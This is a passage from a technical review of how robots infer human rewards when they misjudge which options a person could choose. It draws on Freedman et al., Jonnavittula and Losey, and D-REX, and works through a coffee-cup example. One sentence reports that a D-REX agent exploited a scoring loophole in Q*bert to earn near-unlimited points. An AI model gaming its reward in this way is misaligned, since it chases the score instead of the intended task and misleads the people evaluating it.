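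The five classes cover only cases where the person's choice looks possible to the learner. If the person does something outside the assumed set, the learner can tell at once that the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. This would happen whenever a perfectly rational person's best option was missing from the set.

The coffee cup example can illustrate all five. Suppose the person always wants the cup upright and picks whichever option spills least. As before, β = 5 and the learner starts undecided between "upright" and "spill".

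| Class | Shares the person could spill | Shares the learner assumes | Choice | Belief in "upright" with the feasible set | Belief with the assumed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0 | 99.3% | 92.4% |
| A2 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 | 92.4% | 99.3% |
| A3 | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 1 | 0 | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| B2 | 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 77.7% | 7.6% |
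| B3 | 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.75 | 77.7% | 2.3% |

In the three A classes, the person delivers a full cup, so the learner favours the right reward with either set, and the error changes only its confidence. In both B classes, the person's limit has removed the option they would have preferred, and the learner mistakes the result for a preference. With more than two candidate rewards, an A-class error can also change what the machine does, so Freedman and colleagues ran simulations to measure how much each class worsens the machine's performance.

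### The gridworld experiment

The simulations used four 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in the upper-left corner and moves one cell at a time, straight or diagonally. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal in the lower-right corner or after 35 steps. Each cell has a lava value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava crossed, the goal and the number of steps taken. The learner knows that the goal has a weight of 2 and has to infer the weights on lava and steps.

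The feedback consisted of demonstrations. Freedman and colleagues chose them because they offer many alternatives and are simple to ground.

For each grid, the researchers collected every trajectory that is optimal under at least one candidate reward, then drew pairs of feasible and assumed sets at random from this collection. In each pair, a simulated person picked the best trajectory in the feasible set. The researchers discarded duplicates and any pair in which this choice fell outside the assumed set, and kept drawing until they had six valid pairs per class for each grid, or 24 per class across the four grids. For each valid pair, the learner updated its belief once with the feasible set and once with the assumed set, and the researchers compared the results.

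*Entropy change* is the entropy of the belief formed with the feasible set minus the entropy of the belief formed with the assumed set. A positive value means the wrong set made the learner overconfident. To measure regret, the researchers found the best behaviour under each belief and scored both by the true reward. The baseline learner has the right set but is still uncertain, so regret is negative if the wrong set happens to produce better behaviour.

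| Class | Entropy change | Mean regret | Standard deviation of regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Mean +0.256 | 0.04 | 0.49 | – |
| A2 | Mean −0.256 | −0.04 | 0.49 | – |
| A3 | Positive median | −0.001 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| B2 | Negative median | 0.228 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| B3 | No clear tendency | 2.059 | 6.38 | 24.73 |

Median regret was zero in every class. A wrong set usually shifted the learner's belief, but not enough to change the robot's path, so the differences in mean regret come from a minority of cases.

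One pair has the largest regret, 24.73, and accounts for half of the B3 mean of 2.059. The other 23 pairs average about 1.07, which is still the highest figure in the table. Reaching the goal is worth only 2, so nearly all of the loss in the worst case must come from lava and wasted time.

The mean regrets in the A classes, 0.04 and −0.04, are too small to distinguish from zero. With 24 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.49, the standard error is about 0.10. The A1 and A2 results are also exact mirror images, including the quartiles. Independent random samples would almost never match this closely, so the A2 pairs are probably the A1 pairs with the two sets swapped. If so, the A2 result adds no independent evidence.

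The entropy result for A1 and A2 is much clearer, at more than five standard errors from zero, but its direction is surprising. Learners that assumed too little were overconfident, and learners that assumed too much were underconfident. This is the opposite of the coffee table, where the larger set makes the learner more confident, and of what Jonnavittula and Losey prove under their own assumptions.

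Freedman and colleagues do not explain the direction. One possible reason is that a larger set can contain near misses. Suppose the assumed set is {0, 1} and the person spills nothing. Adding the option of spilling 0.25 lowers the belief in "upright" from 99.3% to 99.2%, because even someone who wanted the cup upright might have made that small mistake. The effect could be larger in a grid, which contains many paths of nearly equal quality, but Freedman and colleagues do not test this.

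### A person who only considers paths to the goal

Random sets do not resemble any real person's limits, so Freedman and colleagues added a fifth grid with a more realistic limit. The word "goal" suggests to most people the place where a task ends, so the simulated person considers only trajectories that finish at the goal. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes that the person considered every trajectory that is optimal under some candidate reward.

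The two sets differ by one trajectory, which avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. It would have been the better demonstration, but the person does not think of it and instead demonstrates a long trajectory that crosses lava to reach the goal. The learner treats the better trajectory as one the person rejected, so its belief about lava and time is badly wrong. Regret was 0.666, almost three times the B2 average, and the entropy change was −0.614, so the learner was also underconfident.

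This is the only case in the paper modelled on a human bias. It is B2 in the classification, because the learner's assumed set contains everything the person considered plus something better.

### How feedback can teach the opposite

The worst outcome in the experiment occurs when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set under the true reward. If the set has *n* options, the Boltzmann model gives the worst one the lowest probability, which is at most 1/*n*. Under the opposite reward the same option is the best, so its probability is at least 1/*n*. Unless all the options are equally good, the choice is therefore evidence against the true reward and for its opposite at every β above zero.

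Freedman and colleagues show this with a person who has two poor paths to choose from and takes the one with slightly less lava. The true reward penalises both lava and time. One learner has a B2 set, which adds shorter paths that cross just as much lava, so it infers that the person dislikes lava but *likes* long journeys. Another learner has a B3 set, in which the chosen path is the longest and crosses the most lava, so it infers that the person wants as much lava and time as possible.

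The last two rows of the coffee table differ in the same way. The B3 set leaves out the option of spilling everything. Under "upright", the weights of the four remaining options add up to 1.3921, so the probability of choosing 0.75 is 0.02352 / 1.3921 = 0.0169. Under "spill" they add up to 59.19, and the probability is 42.52 / 59.19 = 0.7184. The belief in "upright" becomes

0.0169 / (0.0169 + 0.7184) = 2.3%.

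With all five options, the probability under "spill" was only 0.2048, because someone who wanted to spill would usually have emptied the cup. If the assumed set leaves out emptying the cup, spilling 0.75 looks like the best that person could do.

In the B2 row, the learner still has one piece of evidence in the person's favour, because they did not empty the cup. Freedman and colleagues point out that B2 always gives some protection of this kind. The assumed set contains the whole feasible set, so if the person had at least two options, the learner's set includes one that is worse than their choice. This protection may not be enough. The belief in "upright" is 7.6% instead of 2.3%, but either learner would empty the cup and have a regret of 1 against a learner that knew the feasible set.

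The protection also disappears if the person had only one option, like the shopper in the paper's opening example. If the shopper would have preferred the dull pack, the flashy pack is the worse of the two in the learner's set, and the learner moves directly away from the shopper's real preferences. This complete reversal happens because the learner's set includes a pack the shopper couldn't choose, as well as the whole feasible set.

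### Why the average regret can be zero

Freedman and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions a wrong assumed set does no harm on average. Let X and Y be any two sets of options. Let *R*(X, *c*) be the true reward a robot earns if it interprets feedback *c* using X and then acts on what it learned. Let $c_X$ be the feedback the person gives when their feasible set is X.

Suppose first that the person has X and the learner assumes Y. The regret is what the robot would have earned with the right set minus what it does earn:

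$$R(X, c_X) - R(Y, c_X)$$

If the person has Y and the learner assumes X, the regret is

$$R(Y, c_Y) - R(X, c_Y)$$

If the person would give the same feedback in both situations, so that $c_X = c_Y = c$, the two regrets become *R*(X, *c*) − *R*(Y, *c*) and *R*(Y, *c*) − *R*(X, *c*), which add up to zero. If the two situations are also equally likely, and the same holds for every pair of sets, the expected regret is zero. The same argument applies to entropy change. In the table for the coffee example, swapping the sets in the A1 row gives the A2 row, and the learner's entropy is 0.33 bits too high in one row and 0.33 bits too low in the other.

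The A classes meet the same-feedback condition, at least for a person who always picks the best option, because both sets contain the best option overall. Swapping the sets of an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, so if the researchers drew the sets symmetrically, the theorem predicts a mean regret of zero for A3. The experiment found −0.001. The theorem also predicts a mean entropy change of zero. The positive median may be due to chance or to the way the researchers drew the pairs.

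The theorem does not cover limits that remove the option the person would have preferred. The coffee user spills 0.75 when they have two options but would spill nothing if they had all five, so the feedback depends on the set. Swapping the sets does not produce a compensating gain. In the swapped case, the person can choose any of the five options and spills nothing, while the learner assumes they could only spill 0.75 or 1. Because that choice is impossible under the assumed set, the learner falls back on its default. The original case has a regret of 1, and the experiment would have discarded the swapped case.

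The same is true of every pair in class B. After a swap, the best option is available to the person but missing from the assumed set, so a person who always picks the best option reveals the error by picking something outside the set. The cancellation therefore works only for limits that do not change what the person does, so it does not work for a joystick that cannot keep a cup level.

A designer who always assumes that people could have shown any trajectory also violates the requirement that the two errors be equally likely. This designer will overestimate what people could have done far more often than underestimate it, so the gains from one kind of error will not offset the losses from the other.

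### A perfect chooser and a learner that expects mistakes

The learner's formula allows for mistakes, but the simulated person never makes any. So even a learner with the right set has a wrong model of the person, and the belief the experiment treats as correct is not the best one attainable.

The A2 row of the coffee table shows the consequence. A learner that correctly modelled the person as always picking the best option would assign 100% to "upright" after they spilled nothing. With the feasible set and β = 5, the learner reaches only 92.4%, because it allows for the chance that someone who wanted to spill kept the cup level by accident. The learner with too large a set reaches 99.3% because its two errors partly cancel. Overestimating how often the person makes mistakes lowers its confidence, but counting bad options the person never had as ones they rejected raises it.

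A set that is too large can also help in A2 for a reason that does not depend on noise. The person's choice is better than everything else in the assumed set, so the learner infers the right preference even though it wrongly treats the other options as ones the person considered and rejected. In B2, the same mistake makes it infer the wrong preference, because the person would have taken one of the extra options if they could.

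A regret below zero thus means that the robot did better than one whose model of the person was also wrong. It does not mean that a wrong set can beat a learner with an accurate model in general. If people made mistakes at the rate the learner assumed, and their rewards followed its prior, using the feasible set would give the highest expected reward.

### The case for a large assumed set

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers may do better to err towards a large assumed set, because regret tended to be negative in A2, and a larger set makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. They inferred this from their results and did not test it as a strategy.

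The A2 half of the argument is weak, since the measured mean was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.10, and the true mean could easily be zero. The B3 half has more support. If the assumed set grows until it contains everything the person could do, a B3 error turns into a B2 error, and the average regret for B2 was about a ninth of that for B3.

However, adding options to an assumed set can raise or lower the belief in "upright", depending on whether the person had those options. Adding the option of emptying the cup to the B3 set raises the belief from 2.3% to 7.6%, because the person could have emptied it and did not. Adding a perfectly level cup to a set that contains only 0.75 and 1 lowers the belief from 77.7% to 9.3%.

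The advice also depends on how often each class occurs, which we cannot tell from the experiment because it used 24 pairs of every class. A set that is too large produces an A2 error if the person can still choose their favourite option despite their limits, and a B2 error if they cannot. For someone with a two-axis joystick and a full cup, B2 is more likely. An assumed set that lies inside the feasible set cannot produce a class B error, and the mean regret for A1 was only 0.04. These results therefore do not rule out the smaller set that Jonnavittula and Losey recommend.

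The way the researchers built their sets also limits how far the results apply to people like the coffee user. Every trajectory in the experiment was optimal under some candidate reward. Spilling exactly 75% of a cup is optimal under neither "upright" nor "spill", so a set built this way would leave out the coffee user's best attempt. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that their random sets were unrealistic and planned to use sets based on actual human biases.

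They also left corrections and other kinds of feedback to future work. The classification applies easily to corrections. The example in which a person could push a robot arm only along a diagonal, while the learner assumed that every direction was open, is a B2 case because the person would have preferred to push straight up. The measured regrets may not apply to corrections, because a correction needs a grounding, and an error in the grounding could add to an error in the set or partly hide it.

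### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the five-class experiment in 2025 or 2026, with demonstrations or with corrections. Researchers still commonly assume the large set. Larian and colleagues, for example, compare each demonstrated action with every action available in that state. Li and colleagues, who studied the arm that finished its pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, by contrast allow for a demonstrator who can take only some of the robot's actions, and accept that those actions may be unknown to the learner. They reward progress between states and ignore the actions that produced it, so they don't have to estimate the demonstrator's set. This suits a joystick that makes a person slow, but it would help less with the coffee, where the person's limit affects the state of the cup.

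*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest recent test of unnoticed options. It simulates drivers on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, where a car on ice has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. A driver who pays full attention steers around the ice, while one with a strong tendency to ignore it drives straight over it and risks hitting a parked car. The paper reports that standard reward inference, which assumes full attention, is not guaranteed to recover the decisions of inattentive drivers. The problem differs slightly from the shopper's, because the driver can still choose the safe route but misjudges the alternatives. The study therefore supports the general concern about attention but does not measure any of the five classes.

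Economists have studied a similar problem for longer, because the Boltzmann formula, which they call *logit*, is their standard model of consumer choice. Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015), in *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, simulated people who rule out options that fail some minimum requirement. Models that ignored this step, or described it wrongly, underestimated by 30–50% how much people stood to gain or lose.

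A wrong set can also reverse an economic conclusion. *The Choice Set Matters* (Campbell 2026, working paper) simulates sales of 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets. The simulated shoppers care less about price if they are richer, and the parameter for this effect is set to +13.96. A specialty shop sells premium versions of the cereals, but only in the richer markets. An analyst who does not know about the shop and counts its customers as buying nothing estimates the parameter at −2.36 and concludes that richer shoppers care *more* about price. When the shop is included, the same method recovers the true value.

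The analyst's set here is too small, whereas the worst reversals in the gridworlds came from sets that wrongly included better options. The cases differ in what happens to choices outside the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues would have the learner treat a purchase from an unknown shop as a sign that its assumptions are wrong. Campbell's analyst records such a purchase as a decision not to buy, which is false evidence about what the shopper wanted.

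## The case for assuming the person can do less

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that a robot assume a person has too few options rather than too many. They were thinking of assistive robots, whose users may be elderly, inexperienced or physically disabled and often cannot show the robot the behaviour they want. They argue that a robot that assumes too few options can at worst learn nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes too many can become certain of the wrong reward.

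### Learning by elimination

The comparison of the two errors rests on three assumptions. The person always picks the best option in the feasible set, which corresponds to an infinite β. The assumed set always contains the option the person picked. No two trajectories earn the same reward, so every set has a single best option under each candidate reward.

Under these assumptions, the learner uses Bayes' rule to rule out rewards. It keeps a reward if the demonstration is the best trajectory in the assumed set under that reward, because a person with that reward was certain to choose it. If another trajectory in the set scores higher, the learner discards the reward, since a perfect chooser would have taken that trajectory instead. The remaining rewards keep their prior odds relative to one another. Ties would complicate this, because a person indifferent between two trajectories would choose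 each only some of the time.

The coffee cup can illustrate both errors if we add a third candidate reward to "upright" and "spill". The new reward favours spilling about 70% of the cup, so a trajectory scores −|*s* − 0.7|. As before, the person wants the cup upright, can spill only 0.75 or 1, and spills 0.75. The three rewards are equally likely at first.

| Assumed set | Rewards that survive | Belief in "upright" | Entropy |
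|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 only (too small) | All three | 33% | 1.58 bits |
| 0.75 and 1 (the feasible set) | "Upright" and "about 70%" | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (too large) | "About 70%" | 0% | 0 bits |

The first proposition is that overestimating the person makes the learner overconfident and underestimating them makes it cautious. The learner keeps a reward only if the demonstration beats every other trajectory in the assumed set under that reward. Adding trajectories can therefore only eliminate rewards, so a learner with too large a set keeps at most as many rewards as one with the feasible set, and a learner with too small a set keeps at least as many. If all rewards start out equally likely, keeping fewer of them means lower entropy. Jonnavittula and Losey call the overconfident learner risk-seeking and the cautious one risk-averse, but these terms describe the learner's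 confidence rather than how the robot then acts.

The second proposition is that overestimating the person's options can, at worst, make the learner completely certain of a wrong reward. The person's best feasible option may not be the best in the larger set the learner assumes, so the learner can discard the true reward. If only one wrong reward remains, the learner is certain of it. This happens in the last row of the table, where the robot concludes that the person likes to spill about 70% of the coffee and reproduces the demonstration. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so no later demonstration would restore the robot's belief in "upright".

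Underestimating what the person could do cannot eliminate the true reward, because an option that is the best of everything they could do is also the best of any smaller set that contains it. According to the third proposition, the learner at worst eliminates nothing and keeps its prior belief. If the assumed set contains only the demonstration, every reward gives the demonstration a probability of 1, even for a finite β. With the original two rewards and β = 5, an assumed set that contains only 0.75 leaves the belief in "upright" at 50%, compared with 77.7% for the feasible set and 7.6% for all five options.

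### How safe is learning nothing?

A robot that has learned nothing still has to choose what to do. At 50% "upright" and 50% "spill", every option in the coffee example has the same expected reward, so the arm has no reason to prefer a full cup to an empty one. Its behaviour then depends on what the designer has told it to do when undecided. A cautious belief protects the user only if the robot responds by asking, waiting or doing something harmless.

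The result also depends on the prior. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure of "spill", with 5% on each of the other two rewards, which gives an entropy of 0.57 bits. With the feasible set, the demonstration eliminates "spill" and leaves the other two equally likely, so the entropy rises to 1 bit. A learner that assumes only 0.75 was possible stays 90% sure of "spill", so it is wrong but more confident than the learner with the feasible set. Underestimating what the person could do is cautious in that it keeps the learner close to its prior, but this helps only if the prior was reasonable.

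Real people also make mistakes, unlike the person in the first three propositions. At β = 5, someone who wants the cup upright but can spill only 0.75 or 1 will empty it 22.3% of the time. After seeing an empty cup, a learner that assumes the person had no alternatives still assigns "upright" a probability of 50%. A learner that uses the feasible set assigns it 22.3%, and one that assumes all five options were available assigns it 0.7%. In this example, assuming the smallest set also reduces the harm from a mistake, because the learner infers less from any demonstration.

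### Waiting for the person to show more

A robot that does not know the feasible set could start with the demonstrations it has seen and wait for the person to reveal other options. The fourth proposition shows that this can take a very long time. People teaching a task try to demonstrate good behaviour, so the robot rarely sees the poor alternatives it needs for comparison.

Jonnavittula and Losey rescale the rewards so that the worst feasible option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst option is most likely to appear when only one option scores 1 and all the others score 0, because the person then has the least reason to choose something else. If there are *n* options, the probability that a single demonstration shows one particular worst option is then 1/(exp(β) + *n* − 1). The probability that it appears at least once in *N* demonstrations is therefore at most

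$$1 - \left[\frac{n - 2 + \exp\beta}{n - 1 + \exp\beta}\right]^N$$

The example sets β = 5 and has two options, tilting the mug or flipping it over. Each demonstration has a 0.7% chance of showing the flip, so after 50 demonstrations the robot has at most a 29% chance of having seen it. By the same formula, the robot would need 104 demonstrations to have an even chance of seeing it.

The wait is this long because flipping the mug is so much worse than tilting it. In our coffee example, spilling everything is only 0.25 worse than spilling 0.75, so three demonstrations would be enough for a 53% chance of seeing a full spill. But the learner also learns less from alternatives that are likely to appear. Comparing the 0.75 spill with a single alternative of 0.8 raises its belief in "upright" from 50% to only 56%, while an alternative of 1 raises it to 78%. A person who is trying to teach well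 will seldom show the most informative alternatives, so the robot has to generate them itself.

### Alternatives made from noise

One way to generate worse behaviour is to add random mistakes to a demonstration. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) did this with a method called D-REX in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to copy the demonstrations. It then runs the copy many times, replacing more and more of its actions with random ones, and assumes that runs with more random actions are worse. A neural network learns a reward that ranks the runs in this order, applying the two-option Boltzmann formula to each pair of runs. Finally, the agent trains to maximise this reward.

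The learner can tell which features matter by how they change as the noise increases. If more coffee ends up on the table as the commands become more random, a reward that fits the ranking will penalise spilling. The learner can then follow the trend in the other direction and spill less than its teacher did. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, the learner can ignore it.

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which a learner is guaranteed to beat its teacher. Its learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The condition is

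$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

*J* is the true reward expected from a way of behaving, π* is the best possible policy, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The left side is how far the teacher falls short of the best policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the features of the learner's behaviour are from those of the best behaviour, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any single state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the reward error by 200. If the learned reward is accurate enough, a learner can surpass a poor teacher more easily than a good one.

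D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, two with simulated robots and seven in Atari games. The improvement was 77% on one robot and 418% on the other. These figures come from the best of three training runs, and in one game, Q\*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The demonstrators were software agents that the researchers had stopped training early. They performed badly because they had not learned to do better, whereas the coffee user knows what a level cup looks like but cannot produce one. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether noise reveals what someone with a restricted interface wants.

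The method also depends on noise making performance worse. Brown and colleagues found that performance fell almost steadily as they added noise in their tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex ones. For example, a robot stuck against a table leg might do better after a few random movements.

### Building a set from simpler inputs

Jonnavittula and Losey also use noise, but they add alternatives that would have taken the person less effort. They reason that people who can steer an arm along a complicated path can usually also produce a similar path with fewer commands or steadier ones. Their algorithm builds the assumed set in four steps:

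1. Collect the person's demonstrations.
2. Put the demonstrations in the assumed set.
3. Generate noisier, sparser and steadier versions of each demonstration and add them to the set.
4. Update the belief about the reward by comparing the demonstrations with everything in the set.

The noisy versions represent small slips, such as pressing the joystick up instead of right. The algorithm draws a random disturbance σ and bends the demonstrated trajectory ξ into ξ′ = ξ + *A*σ, where the matrix *A* determines the shape of the bend. Losey and colleagues use a similar deformation to turn a push into a full trajectory.

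For the other two kinds, the algorithm works with the person's joystick commands. Let *U* be the whole sequence of commands, $u^t$ the command at time *t*, and *g*(*U*) the trajectory that the commands produce. The sparser version solves

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the demonstration. The second penalises the total size of the commands, which tends to push many of them to exactly zero. The result is roughly what the arm would have done if the person had supervised it less.

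The steadier version keeps the first term and penalises changes from one command to the next:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \lVert u^t - u^{t-1} \rVert^2$$

This represents someone who holds the stick in nearly the same position instead of moving the cup, straightening it and moving it again. In both formulas, λ sets how much similarity the algorithm gives up for simplicity.

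The last step applies Bayes' rule to all *N* demonstrations, using the same assumed set for each:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, C_R) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} r_\theta(\xi)\big)}{\big(\sum_{\xi' \in C_R} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(\xi'))\big)^N}\; P(\theta)$$

The algorithm can work without a model of the person's body, as long as it has a record of their commands and a way to predict how the arm would respond to different ones, which the robot's designer will usually have.

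### What the simpler versions add

The coffee example helps to explain why noise may not be enough. Suppose that the noisy copies of the 0.75 spill are 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose also that the person kept interrupting the movement to straighten the cup, and that without these extra commands the cup would have tipped over completely. With two candidate rewards and β = 5, the beliefs are:

| Assumed set | Belief in "upright" |
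|---|---|
| The demonstration alone: 0.75 | 50% |
| With noisy copies: 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 | 50% |
| With noisy copies and a simpler version that spills everything: 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 1 | 66.2% |
| The feasible set: 0.75, 1 | 77.7% |

The learner gains nothing from the noisy copies because they lie equally far on either side of the demonstration. Under both "upright" and "spill", the person passed up one slightly better option and one slightly worse one. The simpler version is informative because comparing it with the demonstration shows that the person's extra commands saved a quarter of the coffee, and someone who wanted to spill the coffee would be unlikely to give those commands.

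This inference assumes that people put in extra effort to get closer to what they want. But people also press a joystick more often because they have overshot, are confused about which control mode they are in, or have a shaking hand. Suppose the coffee user has a tremor, and the shaking causes some of the spill. A steadier version of the same movement might then spill only half the cup. If this replaces the simpler version in the table, the assumed set becomes 0.5, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, and the belief in "upright" falls to 33.8%, because the learner treats the extra joystick work as an attempt to spill more.

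This person also lacks a steady hand, so the algorithm has added an option from outside the feasible set. The noisy copy that spills 0.7 is outside it too. Jonnavittula and Losey describe their approach as erring towards underestimation, because it treats the demonstrations as roughly the limit of what the person can do. But the algorithm does not check that the person could have produced the alternatives it generates. What counts as simple depends on the person, and some people may find it harder to hold a stick still for ten seconds than to tap it repeatedly.

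The settings matter too. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the method needs tuning and that the right settings may depend on the environment. If λ is very small, the simpler versions are almost identical to the demonstration and add almost no information. The number of copies of each kind also affects the result, because every copy adds a term to the denominator. With 20 noisy copies at 0.7, 20 at 0.8 and a single version that spills everything, the belief in "upright" is only 51.8%.

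### Four simulated limits

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people, each with a different limit.

| Environment | Task | What limited the person |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | Steer a point to a goal while avoiding lava | Could see only a short distance around the point |
| Cartpole | Keep a pole balanced upright | Could change the input only so often |
| Lander | Land a craft on the moon | Could change the input only so often |
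| Swarm | Guide three cars through an obstacle course | Could control only one car at a time, though all three kept moving |

The limit on how often the person could change the input imitates human reaction time, and the limit in Swarm comes from the interface. The person in Lavaworld is limited by what they know, like the shopper who did not notice the cheaper pack of peanuts. They may walk into lava they would have avoided if they had seen it.

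The researchers compared four learners. The first was given the exact feasible set, which is possible only in a simulation. The second used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, and assumed that the person could have demonstrated anything. The third used D-REX, modified to omit the ranking, and compared the demonstrations only with noisy copies of them. The fourth used the full algorithm. Each learner chose from a list of candidate rewards handwritten for each environment. The researchers measured the probability each learner assigned to the true reward, and compared the entropy of its beliefs with that of the learner given the feasible set.

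The full algorithm inferred what the simulated people wanted from their limited demonstrations. Across the four environments, the learner that assumed too much was overconfident, while the two that used generated alternatives were overly cautious. The simulated people had various values of β, so the pattern in the first proposition does not seem to depend on the person never making mistakes. But in all four environments the limit prevents the person from showing good behaviour, so the results don't show how the learners compare when a limit doesn't change what the person does. Freedman, Shah and Dragan found the opposite pattern with random sets of paths, which led them to lean towards large sets.

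### Ten people with a joystick

For the user study, ten students at Virginia Tech controlled a seven-jointed robot arm with a two-axis joystick. Their average age was 22. Each of them tried to demonstrate three tasks, and in each task the researchers had made it hard or impossible to show the desired behaviour:

- In the first task, participants had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate to get around the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the position of its hand.
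- In the second, they had to stack a marker carefully while the researchers added random noise to the arm's motion.
- In the third, they had to carry a cup of coffee upright. The researchers had linked the arm's movement to its rotation, so moving the cup across the table also tilted it.

Participants gave three to five demonstrations of each task. The researchers ran three learners on them: the standard method, which assumes any demonstration is possible, the one that uses only noisy copies, and the full algorithm. Every participant's demonstrations went through all three, so differences in teaching ability could not favour one method. The reward was a weighted sum of features, and the weights could take any value. For the full algorithm, the researchers estimated the weights with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a belief that is too complicated to calculate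 exactly.

They scored the results in two ways. Error was the distance between the true weights and the average of the estimated weights. Regret was the true reward of the best possible trajectory minus the true reward of the trajectory the robot chose after learning. Because the baseline is the best possible trajectory rather than the participant's own attempt, a robot that copied a participant who spilled the cup would have positive regret.

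The standard method learned to repeat what people had shown it, including the parts they could not help. Comparing the demonstrations with noisy copies did not sufficiently reveal what people meant. The full algorithm estimated the weights more accurately than either of these methods and produced nearly optimal trajectories. When participants saw what the robot had learned, they also rated the full algorithm higher than the other two on a seven-point scale, and the differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.01). They were asked whether the robot had learned their objective, behaved intuitively and gone beyond their demonstrations, and whether they would trust it and use the method again. One participant called the full algorithm the only method they would trust.

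These results support the claim that a standard learner treats an interface's limits as preferences, and that comparing demonstrations with simpler inputs can reduce the problem. They are weaker evidence for underestimating what people can do in general. The learner with noisy copies also assumed a small set of alternatives but did worse than the full algorithm, so the choice of alternatives matters as well as their number. That learner also didn't rank noisier behaviour as worse, as D-REX does, so the study does not show how the original D-REX would have done.

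The limits people faced also suited the method unusually well. The participants were young students with no reported disability, and the researchers imposed the same restriction on everyone in a task. A student whose joystick cannot rotate the robot's hand still has steady fingers, and so could probably have produced a version of the demonstration with fewer or smoother commands. This is less certain for people with a tremor, muscle spasms or fatigue, who are among those the method is meant to help. In the second task, unlike the other two, random noise made the outcome of a command unpredictable but did not remove any commands from the joystick.

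None of the three tasks let people demonstrate exactly what they wanted, so the study could not measure how much a capable user loses by being underestimated. The coffee example suggests that the loss depends on which alternatives remain. Suppose someone can spill any of the five shares and delivers a full cup. Comparing this with all five options gives a belief in "upright" of 99.3%. Comparing it only with emptying the cup also gives 99.3%, while comparing it only with a spill of 0.05 gives 56%. A small set can therefore be almost as informative as a complete one if it contains an option that would have been excellent under a rival reward. Brown and colleagues similarly prove that seven comparisons are enough to eliminate 99% of the possible reward weights if each comparison cuts the space of weights at random. They add that no one can draw such comparisons in practice without knowing the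 true reward.

### After the first study

No published study appears to have tested the algorithm with disabled users. Researchers still regard imperfect teachers as an obstacle to assistive robots in the home. Botti's *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* lists such teachers alongside communication errors and unstructured environments.

Assuming the person can do less also appears to be untested with corrections. *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a Virginia Tech dissertation, presents underestimating people as a method for poor demonstrations without corrective feedback. For good demonstrations with plenty of feedback, it describes a separate algorithm, SARI, which learns over repeated interactions. Mehta and Losey do learn from corrections, but they compare each correction with slightly deformed copies and leave out the sparser and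 steadier versions. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (2025), a review of his group's work, Losey writes that a robot can learn from demonstrations, corrections and preferences together by comparing each input with the alternatives the person did not select. Sparser and steadier versions of a correction could naturally serve as those alternatives, though this does not show that they would work.

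Comparing a correction only with sparser versions of it might keep the learner from inferring too much, as suggested by the example of the arm that a person could push only along a diagonal, raising a cup and moving it away from a laptop at once. A sparser version of that push is a shorter push along the same line, and the sparsest is no push at all, which leaves the robot's own plan unchanged. The person could have chosen any of these alternatives, so the learner infers only that moving up the diagonal was an improvement, not that the person cares about the laptop. Adding noisy copies of the push would bring that mistake back, because some of them tilt towards straight up, a direction in which the person could not have pushed.

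## Why the two analyses disagree

Freedman and colleagues measured overconfidence in learners that assumed too few options, while Jonnavittula and Losey proved that assuming too few makes a learner cautious. Both findings can be true because adding an option can raise or lower a learner's confidence, depending on which rewards would have made that option attractive.

### The effect of one extra option

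Suppose the options in a set *C* have a total Boltzmann weight *Z* under reward θ, and the person picks option *c*, which has weight $w_c$. Adding an option *e* with weight $w_e$ changes the probability of that choice to

$$P(c \mid \theta, C \cup \{e\}) = \frac{w_c}{Z + w_e} = \frac{w_c}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + w_e}$$

$$= P(c \mid \theta, C)\,\big[1 - P(e \mid \theta, C \cup \{e\})\big]$$

The bracket is the probability that someone with reward θ would have passed over the new option. It is small if θ makes *e* attractive, so the observed choice becomes much less probable under such a θ, while its probability barely changes if θ makes *e* a poor option. With two candidate rewards, adding *e* therefore shifts belief away from the one under which the person would have been more likely to pick it.

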